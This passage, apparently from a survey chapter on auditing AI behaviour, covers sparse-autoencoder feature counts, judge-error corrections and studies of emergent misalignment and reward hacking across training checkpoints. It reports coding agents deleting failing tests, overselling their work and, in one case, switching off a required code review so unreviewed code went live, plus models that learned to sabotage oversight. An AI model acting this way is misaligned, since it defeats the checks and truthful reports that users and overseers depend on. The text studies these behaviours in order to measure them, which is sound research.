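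$$v_i = \max_t\, a_{t,i}$$

where *a*<sub>t,i</sub> is the strength of feature *i* at token *t*. Suppose a coding agent writes "Sorry, deleted the test". With invented values for three of the words, the calculation is:

| Feature | "Sorry" | "deleted" | "test" | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologies | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Removing files | 0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Software testing | 0 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
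| Cookery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the text's SAE embedding. When counting, Jiang and colleagues record only whether each feature activated at all, so an agent that mentioned fifty deletions could get the same label as one that mentioned a single deletion. The embedding also doesn't show that the apology was for the deletion, and "I did not delete the test" might activate the deletion feature too.

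The second model's features have labels, unlike the numbers in an ordinary embedding, so an investigator can keep the features about conduct and discard those about topic. Jiang and colleagues tried this on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as shopping or travel times. Using only the 500 features with labels closest to "step by step reasoning" grouped them by how they were written, and one group contained solutions that relied on words like "First" and "Then".

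The same property helps with searching. When the researchers searched for a model stuck in a repetitive loop, an ordinary embedding returned a text about repetitive loops, while the SAE embedding returned a text that was stuck in one.

### Comparing models by counting features

To find what distinguishes one model, Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of its answers in which each feature activates, then subtract the highest share among the other models. They take up to 200 features with the largest differences and relabel them using examples from the answers. A language model condenses the labels into at most ten hypotheses, and an LLM judge checks every answer for each hypothesised behaviour.

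The researchers first tested the feature counts on texts with known differences. GPT-5 scored how well the top five features matched the right answer, giving 1 for the same meaning and 0.5 for a related one. The average was 0.75 for film genres and 0.80 for changes of tone. A language model that read both sets of texts scored 0.90 on genres and 0.78 on tone, so the features had no clear advantage on these easy cases.

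The researchers then compared Grok-4 with nine other leading models of 2025 on 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4 asked for more context or detail most often, 45.6 percentage points ahead of GPT-5, which came second. It also led the next model by 19.3 points in acknowledging that it might have misunderstood the user. One prompt described a carton of eggs and then asked how many eggs had "left the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had never mentioned a basket, and answered several possible versions of the question.

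This tendency appears across a range of chat prompts and fits more than one goal. A model with the goal of answering the right question would ask for clarification, but so would one whose training rewarded it for prolonging conversations. Grok-4 also led GPT-5 by 46.3 points in offering further help, which fits either explanation.

Another comparison shows how much the results depend on the choice of baseline. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming problems, sometimes with a message that it was being evaluated, sometimes with a message that it was being deployed, and sometimes with neither. Compared with no message, the evaluation message made the model 23.4 points more likely to state the problem's objective explicitly. The deployment message also led to more structured answers, making the model 18.2 points more likely to break the problem into steps. Some of the change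 under the evaluation message may therefore come from having any such message. Comparing the two messages directly would better test whether the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being evaluated.

Jiang and colleagues ran the same comparisons with two methods that used language models to list differences between answers, then either summarised or clustered those differences. The table shows how many million tokens each method processed.

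| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summarising | Language model, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models, each against nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| A fine-tuned model against its original | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Evaluation or deployment message against neither | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The saving is greatest with many models because the reader labels each answer once and the investigator can reuse the labels, whereas the other methods must reread the answers for each comparison. The SAE's hypotheses also described larger differences on average. More of these hypotheses passed the judge's check when there were many models, but with two sets of answers the methods were about equally reliable. The clustering method also found Grok-4's habit of inviting further conversation, with a difference of 46.1 points.

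The check was lenient, because a hypothesis passed if the judge found a difference of more than one percentage point in the same answers that had suggested the hypothesis. If a behaviour appears in 5% of answers, two identical models will typically differ by about one point over 1,000 prompts. Chance cannot explain a gap of 46 points, but it could easily explain some of the smallest differences on the researchers' list, of 1 to 1.5 points.

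The same counts can reveal trends across model generations. Jiang and colleagues collected answers from five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and looked for features that became more common with each generation. Each newer model acknowledged trade-offs or criticisms more often than the last. Offers of a personalised follow-up began with GPT-4.1. The researchers cannot tell from the outputs whether OpenAI intended these changes.

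### Features that occur together

A tendency usually has a condition attached, such as deleting a test when it contradicts the instructions. Investigators can look for such conditions by finding pairs of features that appear together unusually often. Jiang and colleagues measure this with *normalised pointwise mutual information* (NPMI):

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}$$

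*P(i)* and *P(j)* are the shares of texts that contain each feature, and *P(i,j)* is the share that contain both. The result is 1 if the features always appear together, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they never appear together.

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain an apology and 100 mention a deleted file. If the two were unrelated, about one transcript would be expected to contain both. If ten do, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.001/(0.01 × 0.01) = 10, and the NPMI is about 0.33. The researchers used a cut-off of 0.8 in a test on 10,000 texts, so they would have excluded this pair even though it occurs ten times as often as expected by chance. The pair would have to occur in about 60 transcripts to reach the cut-off.

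Many of the pairs with high scores are obvious, like "dog" and "pet", so the researchers also require the two labels to have dissimilar meanings. They tested the method by hiding ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. In one set, the hidden texts were in Croatian and full of emojis, and in another they explained the rules of baseball in slang. The features recovered these combinations. A language model that read all the texts found them only some of the time, and its result could change when the texts were shuffled.

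An investigator can also pair features of prompts with features of responses. This suggested that the OpenAI models increasingly responded to role-play requests by treating objects as people. To check, the researchers wrote 185 new role-play prompts, and GPT-5 treated objects as people almost every time.

They also examined 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open model. Prompts with mathematics, lists or mathematical notation tended to get responses with a "hope" feature. The researchers read the examples and found that many of the mathematical answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The dataset's creators had instructed the model that generated the answers to include this phrase.

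That finding was about the training data, so the researchers then tested Tulu-3 itself with new prompts. It used the phrase, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is built on the same base model, never did. Problems that had several parts and involved a character could trigger the phrase even when they were about programming, which a corpus of mathematical answers would not have revealed. The researchers found this wider trigger by varying five features they had linked to the phrase across the new prompts. A language model that searched the same training data for correlations missed the phrase.

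### Accuracy and frequency

Kempf and colleagues compared the SAE method with the language-model method from the previous section. For each pair of models, they collected answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and used both methods to generate hypotheses. They then tested the hypotheses on 500 other prompts.

Kempf and colleagues changed the SAE method by giving the reader model the prompt as well as the answer, whereas Jiang and colleagues had given it only the answer. The prompt matters because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?" Kempf and colleagues still took the maximum only over the answer's tokens.

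For each test prompt *i*, an LLM judge reads a hypothesis *h* and both models' answers, without knowing which model the hypothesis is about. The verdict *J*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the behaviour is stronger in the expected model's answer, −1 if it is stronger in the other, and 0 if neither answer fits better. With *n* prompts, the two measures from the previous section are

$$\text{frequency}(h) = \frac{\#\{i: J_i \neq 0\}}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy}(h) = \frac{\#\{i: J_i = 1\}}{\#\{i: J_i \neq 0\}}$$

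Jiang and colleagues had scored hypotheses by a difference in frequencies, which in these terms is roughly frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Like the separability score, this score can hide a rare but serious fault. A behaviour that appears in 10% of cases and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears in every case and identifies the right model 55% of the time.

The table shows what the two methods found for a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and for a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite compared with the stable version.

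| Altered or newer model | Method | Hypothesis, shortened | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Qwen | SAE | Gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often with too much confidence | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Gemini | Language model | Uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini | SAE | Uses more table symbols, such as vertical bars and hyphens | 95.7% | 9.2% |

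Both methods therefore detected the harmful advice. The SAE's hypothesis applied to about 86 of the 500 prompts and the language model's to 17, but the SAE's wording also covers advice that is merely counter-intuitive or goes against common practice, so these counts don't show how much more harm it found. The perfect accuracy of the language model's hypothesis is also uncertain, since a hypothesis with a true accuracy of 85% would get 17 out of 17 right about 6% of the time.

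Only the language-model method reported that the fine-tuned Qwen made more factual errors and gave much shorter answers, averaging 68.1 tokens against 495.8 for the original. Both differences are hard for an SAE to detect because no single token marks an answer as short or false. The difference in length may also distort the SAE's counts, because an answer seven times as long gives every feature about seven times as many chances to activate. A feature can then look more typical of one model just because that model writes more.

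The Gemini comparison allowed a check that didn't depend on a judge, because a simple program can count tables and equations. From the stable version to the preview, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Google had not documented these changes, which are fairly trivial. The 13.2-point increase in tables is close to the frequency that the judge gave for the language model's hypothesis, which suggests that the judge's frequencies are reasonable for behaviour that is easy to recognise.

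Three language models also rated every hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting and how abstract it was. Hypotheses from both methods scored similarly low for interest, averaging between 1.8 and 2.7. The language-model method produced more abstract hypotheses, averaging 3.8 to 4.3 against 2.4 to 3.5 for the SAE. An auditor has reason to use the SAE to learn about specific words or formatting, and a language model to learn about a model's general approach. Kempf and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using an SAE to detect features and a language model to summarise them.

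### The assumption that neither method found

The SAE and the language model both missed that one Gemma model had learned to assume its user was female, and they found similar side effects instead. Kempf and colleagues wanted to know whether the methods had missed signs of the assumption in the answers or there were none to find.

The fine-tuning had worked, since the model answered a question about what to wear to a wedding as if the user were a woman. But a language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to reveal such an assumption. The researchers collected 200 answers to each of these prompts from both the original and the fine-tuned model. The judges found the assumption in fewer than 7% of each model's answers. The rate was slightly higher for the original model, but the difference was not significant. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave much the same result.

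The judges were also unreliable. Two answers about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the same judge decided that only one of them assumed a female user. Mistakes like this could hide a small difference between the models, but the main problem was that the corpus contained almost no evidence of the assumption. The wedding question suggests that an investigator who already suspected the assumption could find it from outputs alone. Kempf and colleagues also think that access to the model's internals might have revealed it.

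### What the reader's features leave out

If the reader model has no available feature for a behaviour, a count of features will not show it, however often it occurs in the text. Jiang and colleagues found labels for 61,521 of the 65,536 features in Goodfire's SAE. They suggest that some of the others are missing because Goodfire had removed many harmful features. This gap is a problem for an auditor, since those features are the most likely to label dangerous conduct.

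Features can also fail to activate when they should. In *feature absorption*, a specific feature activates instead of a general one in some of the cases that the general one seems to cover. For example, an SAE might have one feature for deleting files and another for changing test suites. If only the second activates when an agent deletes a test file, the count of file deletions will be too low, and the investigator can't tell this from the label of the file-deletion feature.

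If a feature's label is wrong, its count may be correct but measure something other than what the label says. Relabelling the most important features with examples from the corpus reduces this problem, but it can't help with a feature that was never shortlisted. Jiang and colleagues also found that searches worked best on texts similar to those used to train the SAE and label its features. Goodfire trained its SAE on chatbot conversations, so the SAE may lack useful features for the commands and error messages in a coding agent's transcript. Goodfire's service also accepted at most 2,048 tokens at a time, far fewer than a long agent run contains.

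Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a large Qwen model as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. To stay within the length limit, they split the transcripts into overlapping passages of 1,024 tokens, which they labelled with the features of a smaller Gemma model. Many features meant little by themselves, so they used a language model to group features with similar explanations.

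To test the resulting hypotheses, Yan and colleagues gave a judge two short samples, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first. Twenty-six of the 29 hypotheses based on grouped features significantly improved the judge's answers, compared with 9 of the 20 based on single features and 3 of the 14 that a language model had written from summaries of whole games. Yet three developers of the game environment rated the language model's hypotheses most helpful.

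The test may have been unfair to those hypotheses. Each sample was only 250 tokens long, which is enough to show a change in vocabulary but rarely enough to show a change in strategy over a whole game. The same problem would arise with a coding agent's transcripts. A short passage can show the agent running a delete command, but the investigator may need the rest of the transcript to see that it deleted the only test its code had failed.

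### Adding token probabilities

An investigator with grey-box access to models' token probabilities can also use an SAE to compare the models more directly. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) start with existing text, such as books, code and web pages. For each word, they combine a 768-number embedding of the word in its context with the probability that each of two models gives it. They then train a new SAE on these lists of 770 numbers. The SAE's features pick out groups of words in similar contexts, and they keep the groups that one model predicts clearly better than the other.

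This can reveal differences that don't show up in an average. The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted the text less well than the original overall, but it did better on 17 of the 26 features that distinguished the two. Many of these involved storytelling, web content or particular grammatical constructions.

BehaviorBox measures how well a model predicts existing text, which may differ from the text the model writes. Tjuatja and Neubig therefore generated 500 texts from each of two models with 13 billion parameters and checked eight predictions about which model would use certain strings more often. Six were correct by a statistically significant margin, including predictions about tabs, commas and web addresses.

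Kempf and colleagues tried a related approach with the two versions of Gemini. They looked for the points in an answer where the versions disagreed most about the next token, then had both continue from there 20 times. The continuations differed mainly in formatting, such as whether a heading used hash symbols or bold type. Token probabilities showed exactly where the two versions diverged, but most of those points had little to do with goals.

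## Measuring how often a behaviour occurs, in use and across training checkpoints

Investigators can find a behaviour through clustering, hypothesis generation or feature counts. To measure how often it occurs, they need a precise definition, a set of transcripts and a reliable way to recognise the behaviour in them. They can count it in ordinary use to learn how often people encounter it, or give the same prompts to a series of checkpoints to learn when in training it appeared.

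### Coding agents in real use

In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, which makes tools for analysing agents' transcripts, estimated how often coding agents misbehave in real work (Zhang, 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*). They used Claude Opus 5 to judge about 8,600 sessions, more than half from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. *SWE-chat* (2026) covers developers who use public repositories and chose to install a logging tool, so it may not represent coding inside private companies.

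The researchers counted two behaviours:

- *Overselling success* means leading the user to believe that the work is more complete, or better tested, than the transcript supports.
- *Monitor evasion* means weakening a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission, for instance by skipping a required review or deleting a failing test.

They called a case severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into production.

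| Source of sessions | Monitor evasion, all cases | Monitor evasion, severe | Overselling, all cases | Overselling, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 14.7% | 1.9% | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce | 0.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Transluce's headline figure of about 2% for each behaviour therefore applies only to SWE-chat. Over all the sessions, both severe rates are about 1.1%.

In one case of overselling, an agent updating a project's tests removed one that kept failing. It mentioned the removal in its reasoning but told the user in its summary that it had converted the tests. In a milder case, an agent listed a link on a web page as verified when it could not see the page without logging in. In a severe case of monitor evasion, a project required a reviewer's approval before anyone could add code to the main version. The agent switched off the requirement, added its code and switched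 the requirement back on, and the new code went live automatically.

The evasion rate includes agents that hid a shortcut as well as agents that announced it, because the judge's instructions excused an agent only if the user had approved the specific shortcut, not if the agent had merely been open about taking it.

### How precise the rates are

About 95 of the 4,990 SWE-chat sessions contained severe monitor evasion. A *confidence interval* shows how much such a rate might vary by chance from one sample of sessions to another. The *Wilson interval* works well for rare behaviours. If the behaviour appears in a share *p̂* of *n* sessions, the interval is

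$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If someone repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat, the interval runs from 1.6% to 2.3%.

The formula treats the sessions as independent, but 41 of the severe cases came from a single user. Transluce suggests that this user's sessions may have included unusually explicit rules for code review, which would have given the agents more rules to break. Another sample of developers might include several people like this or none, so the interval understates the uncertainty. An investigator can allow for this by repeatedly drawing users at random, each with all their sessions, and seeing how much the rate changes.

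Session length also affects the rate, because a single instance marks the whole session. If an agent had a 0.5% chance of misbehaving at each turn, 2% of four-turn sessions and 18% of forty-turn sessions would contain misbehaviour. Many sessions have no review process for an agent to evade, so the rate among sessions that do have one must be higher than 1.9%. Transluce did not estimate that rate.

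### What judge errors do to a rate

A judge can miss real cases and can flag innocent sessions. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of innocent sessions that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate is *r*, the judge will on average flag this share of sessions:

$$r_{\text{obs}} = \text{sensitivity}\times r + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-r)$$

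Solving for *r* gives a correction that dates from 1978 and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for LLM judges:

$$r = \frac{r_{\text{obs}} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge flags 2% of sessions, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The true rate is then (0.02 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 sessions, about 112 would contain the behaviour. The judge would flag 101 of these, along with 99 sessions without it, so about half of its flags would be wrong. If the specificity were 98%, the corrected rate would be zero, because false positives alone would account for all the flags.

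For common behaviours, the same errors matter much less and can make the measured rate too low rather than too high. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity overstates true rates below about 9% and understates higher ones. For such a judge, the 34.7% rate of overselling observed in SWE-chat would correspond to a true rate of about 38%.

Investigators have to estimate the judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with human ones, which takes a lot of reading when the behaviour is rare. If people check 200 sessions without the behaviour and find that the judge wrongly flagged two, the estimated specificity is 99%, but the Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.3% to 3.6%. If the judge flagged 2% of the whole corpus, the true rate could then be anything from zero to about 1.9%.

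Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval for the corrected rate that includes this uncertainty. Suppose a corpus has 5,000 sessions, and people have checked 200 sessions without the behaviour and 200 with it. About 92% of the estimate's variance then comes from having checked so few sessions without the behaviour. Adding sessions to the corpus would barely reduce the margin of error, but checking 2,000 sessions without the behaviour instead of 200 would cut it by more than half.

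It is often easier to have people read the sessions the judge flagged. The true rate is then the observed rate times the share of flags that are right, divided by the sensitivity. If half the flags are right, this gives 0.02 × 0.5/0.9, or 1.1% again. Investigators still need to know the sensitivity, which means looking for cases the judge missed.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* that a single pass can be unreliable. They used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, for episodes in which an agent departed from what a developer had asked for or wanted, and the developer objected. The first pass produced 29,896 episodes, and a second pass by the same model rejected 46% of them. In some of the rejected episodes, the developer had never objected, and GPT-5.4 had applied its own idea of how an agent should behave. In others,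 it had assumed facts about files that were not in the log. Two experts read 200 of the surviving episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

Transluce's researchers also tried the judge's instructions on 100 random sessions, read the cases it marked as severe and compared its verdicts with a small set that they had labelled by hand. For each severe case, GPT-5.6 Sol then gave the strongest argument that the agent was innocent and decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed disagreements and revised the instructions.

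These steps should reduce false alarms, but they do much less to find missed cases. Transluce notes that lies of omission were hard to spot, because the judge had to check the entire transcript for something that never happened. The published study doesn't report the finished judge's sensitivity or specificity, so readers cannot correct the 1.9% figure for the judge's errors. The true rate is above zero, because people read some of the cases and confirmed them, but 1.9% could be too high or too low.

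### Why rates from ordinary use are hard to compare

In SWE-chat, newer models seem to oversell less. Transluce's judge found overselling in 54.5% of sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34.5% with Opus 4.6 and 17.4% with Opus 4.7. The Opus 4.7 figure comes from only 46 sessions, but its interval (9% to 31%) is entirely below the Opus 4.6 rate, so chance alone would not easily explain the drop. However, developers chose which model to use for each task, and Transluce warns that this makes comparisons between models unreliable. Monitor evasion did not show a similar decline. Its rate was 6.0% for Opus 4.5, 16.0% for Opus 4.6 and 12.5% for Opus 4.7.

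Tang and colleagues found that the overall rate of misalignment fell during the period they studied, while inaccurate reports by agents about their own work made up a growing share of it. These false reports did not necessarily become more common, because the total was shrinking. For example, if misaligned episodes fall from 100 to 50 and the false reports among them fall from 20 to 15, the share of false reports rises from 20% to 30%. The study also relies on developers noticing a problem and complaining, so it would miss a false report that the developer believed.

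The judge's accuracy may also differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models on biology questions. A judge's score is its sensitivity plus its specificity, minus 1, which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. One judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Correcting both models' results with the same pair of error rates can reverse a comparison, and in one case it gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

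The same mistake could create a false trend in training. Suppose two checkpoints both misbehave in 1% of answers, but the later one writes in a blunter style that the judge tends to mistake for hostility. If the judge's specificity falls from 99% to 97% and its sensitivity stays at 90%, the observed rate roughly doubles, from 1.9% to 3.9%. Investigators comparing checkpoints should therefore have people check the judge on answers from each one.

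### Following a behaviour through training

Comparing checkpoints removes many of the problems with comparing models in ordinary use, because the investigator can give each checkpoint exactly the same work. A basic procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the prompts, the sampling settings and the definition of the behaviour before looking at any results.
2. Collect the same number of answers from the starting model and from every checkpoint.
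3. Mix the answers together and have the judge label them without knowing which checkpoint wrote each one.
4. Plot the rate at each checkpoint with its confidence interval.
5. Train a control model on a harmless version of the same data, and test its checkpoints in the same way.
6. Repeat the training with different *seeds*, the numbers that fix random choices such as the order of the examples.

Small samples can easily suggest a change that is not there. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test in 2 of 200 runs at one checkpoint and in 8 of 200 at the next. The intervals for the two rates, 0.3% to 3.6% and 2.0% to 7.7%, overlap, but this does not rule out a real difference, so the investigator needs to test the difference directly. If the checkpoints were equally likely to delete tests, each of the ten deletions would be about as likely to come from one as from the other, like ten tosses of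 a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2, in either direction, is about 0.1, which is too high to establish a change. With twice as many runs and the same rates, the split would be 16 to 4, and the probability would fall to about 0.01.

Comparing many checkpoints makes a false alarm more likely. With eight independent comparisons and a significance cut-off of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three. A rise that continues over several checkpoints is more convincing than a single high point.

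A confidence interval calculated from one trained model's answers covers only the variation in those answers. Another training run on the same data may produce a model that behaves differently, and testing the first model more thoroughly cannot reveal this.

### Misalignment that appears late

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, applied this approach to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned 12 open models, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained a second copy of each on secure code. They saved about eight checkpoints over some 40 training steps and ran nearly every model with two seeds.

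Schreiber and Goldstein tested the models with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the model would do to someone who betrayed its trust. Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as misaligned if it scored significantly lower than its secure-code twin. Comparing twins removes the effects that any fine-tuning on code would have.

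Two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both seeds. Three more, including Llama-3.1-70B, did so with only one, but their two runs were not always very different. For Llama-3.1-70B, the p-value was below 0.001 with one seed and 0.051 with the other, just above the usual cut-off.

Schreiber and Goldstein then worked backwards from the end of each misaligned run to find the latest checkpoint that did not differ significantly from its twin. They also measured how much of the insecure-coding task the model had learned by that checkpoint, as a percentage of what it had learned by the end of the run.

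| Model | Seed | Latest checkpoint without significant misalignment | Share of the task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | Step 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | Step 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | Step 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | Step 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | Step 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | Step 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | Step 28 | 87.2% |

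In five of the seven runs, stopping training early would have avoided significant misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model learned about the task. These models had mostly learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, so the broader misalignment was not necessary for learning the task.

"Without significant misalignment" is a weaker description than "aligned". A checkpoint passes if its difference from the twin has a p-value of 0.05 or more, which could happen either because there was no misalignment or because the test missed it. Choosing the latest checkpoint that passes also favours checkpoints that passed by chance. The evidence is best for DeepSeek-V3.1, where the difference with one seed stayed near zero up to step 8 and then grew sharply. It is weaker for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base, where misalignment became significant only near the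 end of training, and with only one of the two seeds.

The delay also depends on what the model is learning. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after learning 38.6% of the task. Stopping training early never prevented misalignment while preserving 90% of the task learning. This is partly because of how misalignment was measured. Some of the unfinished sentences used to test for it concern human safety, and a model that has learned to give dangerous medical advice is likely to do badly on those.

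### Eight behaviours instead of one score

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to separate the training task from its wider effects. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, made-up facts and *sycophancy*, which is telling users what they want to hear. They leave out items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data so, for example, they do not use requests for malware to test a model trained on insecure code.

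Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of them, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The controls barely changed, so neither the fine-tuning itself nor the wording of the test prompts can explain most of the effect. The researchers also checked whether the models had become less capable or less coherent, since a confused model can give a harmful answer by mistake.

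They measure a change in a behaviour as a share of the room it had to get worse:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

If a model's rate of deception rises from 50% to 75%, Δ is 0.5, because the rate has moved half of the way from 50% to 100%. A rise from 0% to 25% is also 25 percentage points, but its Δ is only 0.25. This matters for deception because its rate was already 46% to 70% before the harmful fine-tuning.

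Earlier studies often used a single score based on eight open-ended questions. Domingues and colleagues found that this score tracked the average change across the eight behaviours they measured well, but often didn't show which behaviours had changed. Fine-tuning on a set of wrong answers to mathematics problems raised deception by 0.31 on their scale, averaged over the models, while the older score was 0.00. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

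EMERGE uses one seed for each combination and compares models only before and after fine-tuning, so it does not show when a change began. But its results suggest that a curve of the single score across checkpoints could stay flat while deception rose, so an auditor has good reason to plot each behaviour separately.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models became more misaligned, while Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship between size and misalignment. Both results could be right if the effect of size appears mainly in very large models. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in EMERGE has 70 billion.

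### Bad data, bad rewards and reward hacking

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied the share that were harmful. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples gave subtly wrong health advice, but with insecure code it took 75%. A warning sign was already visible in the model's activations when 5% of the examples were harmful.

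Researchers also measured a misaligned model's behaviour as further training repaired it. After 35 steps of training on secure code, with four examples per step, 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned, compared with 0.5% after the same amount of training on good health advice. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misconduct had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance or code. Misalignment and incoherence both increased during training, so for their main comparison they used the latest checkpoint at which less than 5% of the answers were incoherent. Without such a limit, measurements from late in training may reflect the model's growing incoherence.

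In supervised fine-tuning, a model copies example answers, which may carry traces of the character of the model that wrote them. In this experiment, o3-mini instead wrote its own answers and received only a score for each one. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is easy to bring about, perhaps because the model already has some representation of it.

Many developers accidentally reward wrong answers. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward works, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. When Wang and colleagues trained models to do this on real coding problems, the models scored 0% for misalignment on the main test. Yet GPT-4o and o3-mini both became more likely to deceive users about their use of tools and to sabotage oversight. A comparison version of o3-mini trained without reward hacking became less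 likely to sabotage oversight.

Other work suggests that reward hacking spreads beyond the tasks where a model learns it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that learned from examples of low-stakes hacks, then found new hacks in new environments and sometimes misbehaved more broadly. Domingues and colleagues cite 2025 research by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that reward hacking can cause emergent misalignment in production reinforcement learning, the kind developers use for models they release.

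In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned to cheat on number puzzles also cheated on ordinary programming problems. They cheated less often on harder problems, and the researchers think this is because those problems are harder to cheat on successfully. A model may therefore cheat more at a later checkpoint because it has become better at cheating, even if it is no more inclined to try. An investigator can check for this by counting failed attempts as well as successful ones.

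### Recovering the training objective in words

Checkpoints can also help explain what a training process was rewarding. Developers often use a *reward model*, a network that scores answers, and may not know exactly what it favours. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, present a method called Obj-Disco that describes such a reward as a combination of a few objectives in plain language:

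$$r(x,y) \approx C\big(r_1(x,y),\dots,r_k(x,y)\big)$$

Here *r(x,y)* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*. Each *r*<sub>i</sub> is a judge's score for one objective, such as conciseness, and *C* is a simple function, for example a weighted sum.

Obj-Disco adds one objective at a time. It looks for prompts where the objectives found so far predict the reward badly. A language model compares the answers to those prompts across checkpoints and suggests what training might have been encouraging. Obj-Disco then picks the suggestion that most improves the prediction. Suppose conciseness explains most of a reward, but answers that agree with the user score higher than their length predicts. Obj-Disco would select the prompts that produced those answers, and the language model might propose "agrees with the user" as the next objective.

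Obj-Disco accepts an objective only if several judges give consistent scores based on its description and the average score follows a predictable trend over training. Chen and colleagues report that the resulting descriptions capture more than 90% of the behaviour of popular open reward models. In one case study, they used the method to find that a reward model encouraged more permissive answers about illegal acts.

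Obj-Disco needs more than a corpus of outputs. The investigator must have the checkpoints in order, be able to collect answers from each one, and know the reward for every answer. Developers have all this, but an outside auditor usually doesn't. Obj-Disco also requires behaviours to follow a smooth trend, such as steady growth or growth that levels off. This could exclude some important behaviours, since one that is absent for most of training and then suddenly becomes common might not qualify.

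Even a perfect description of the reward only describes what training encouraged, and the model may have learned something else. If every answer that users liked was also polite, a model trained on users' approval could have learned either to seek approval or simply to be polite, because both would earn the same reward during training.

### What a trend adds to a single measurement

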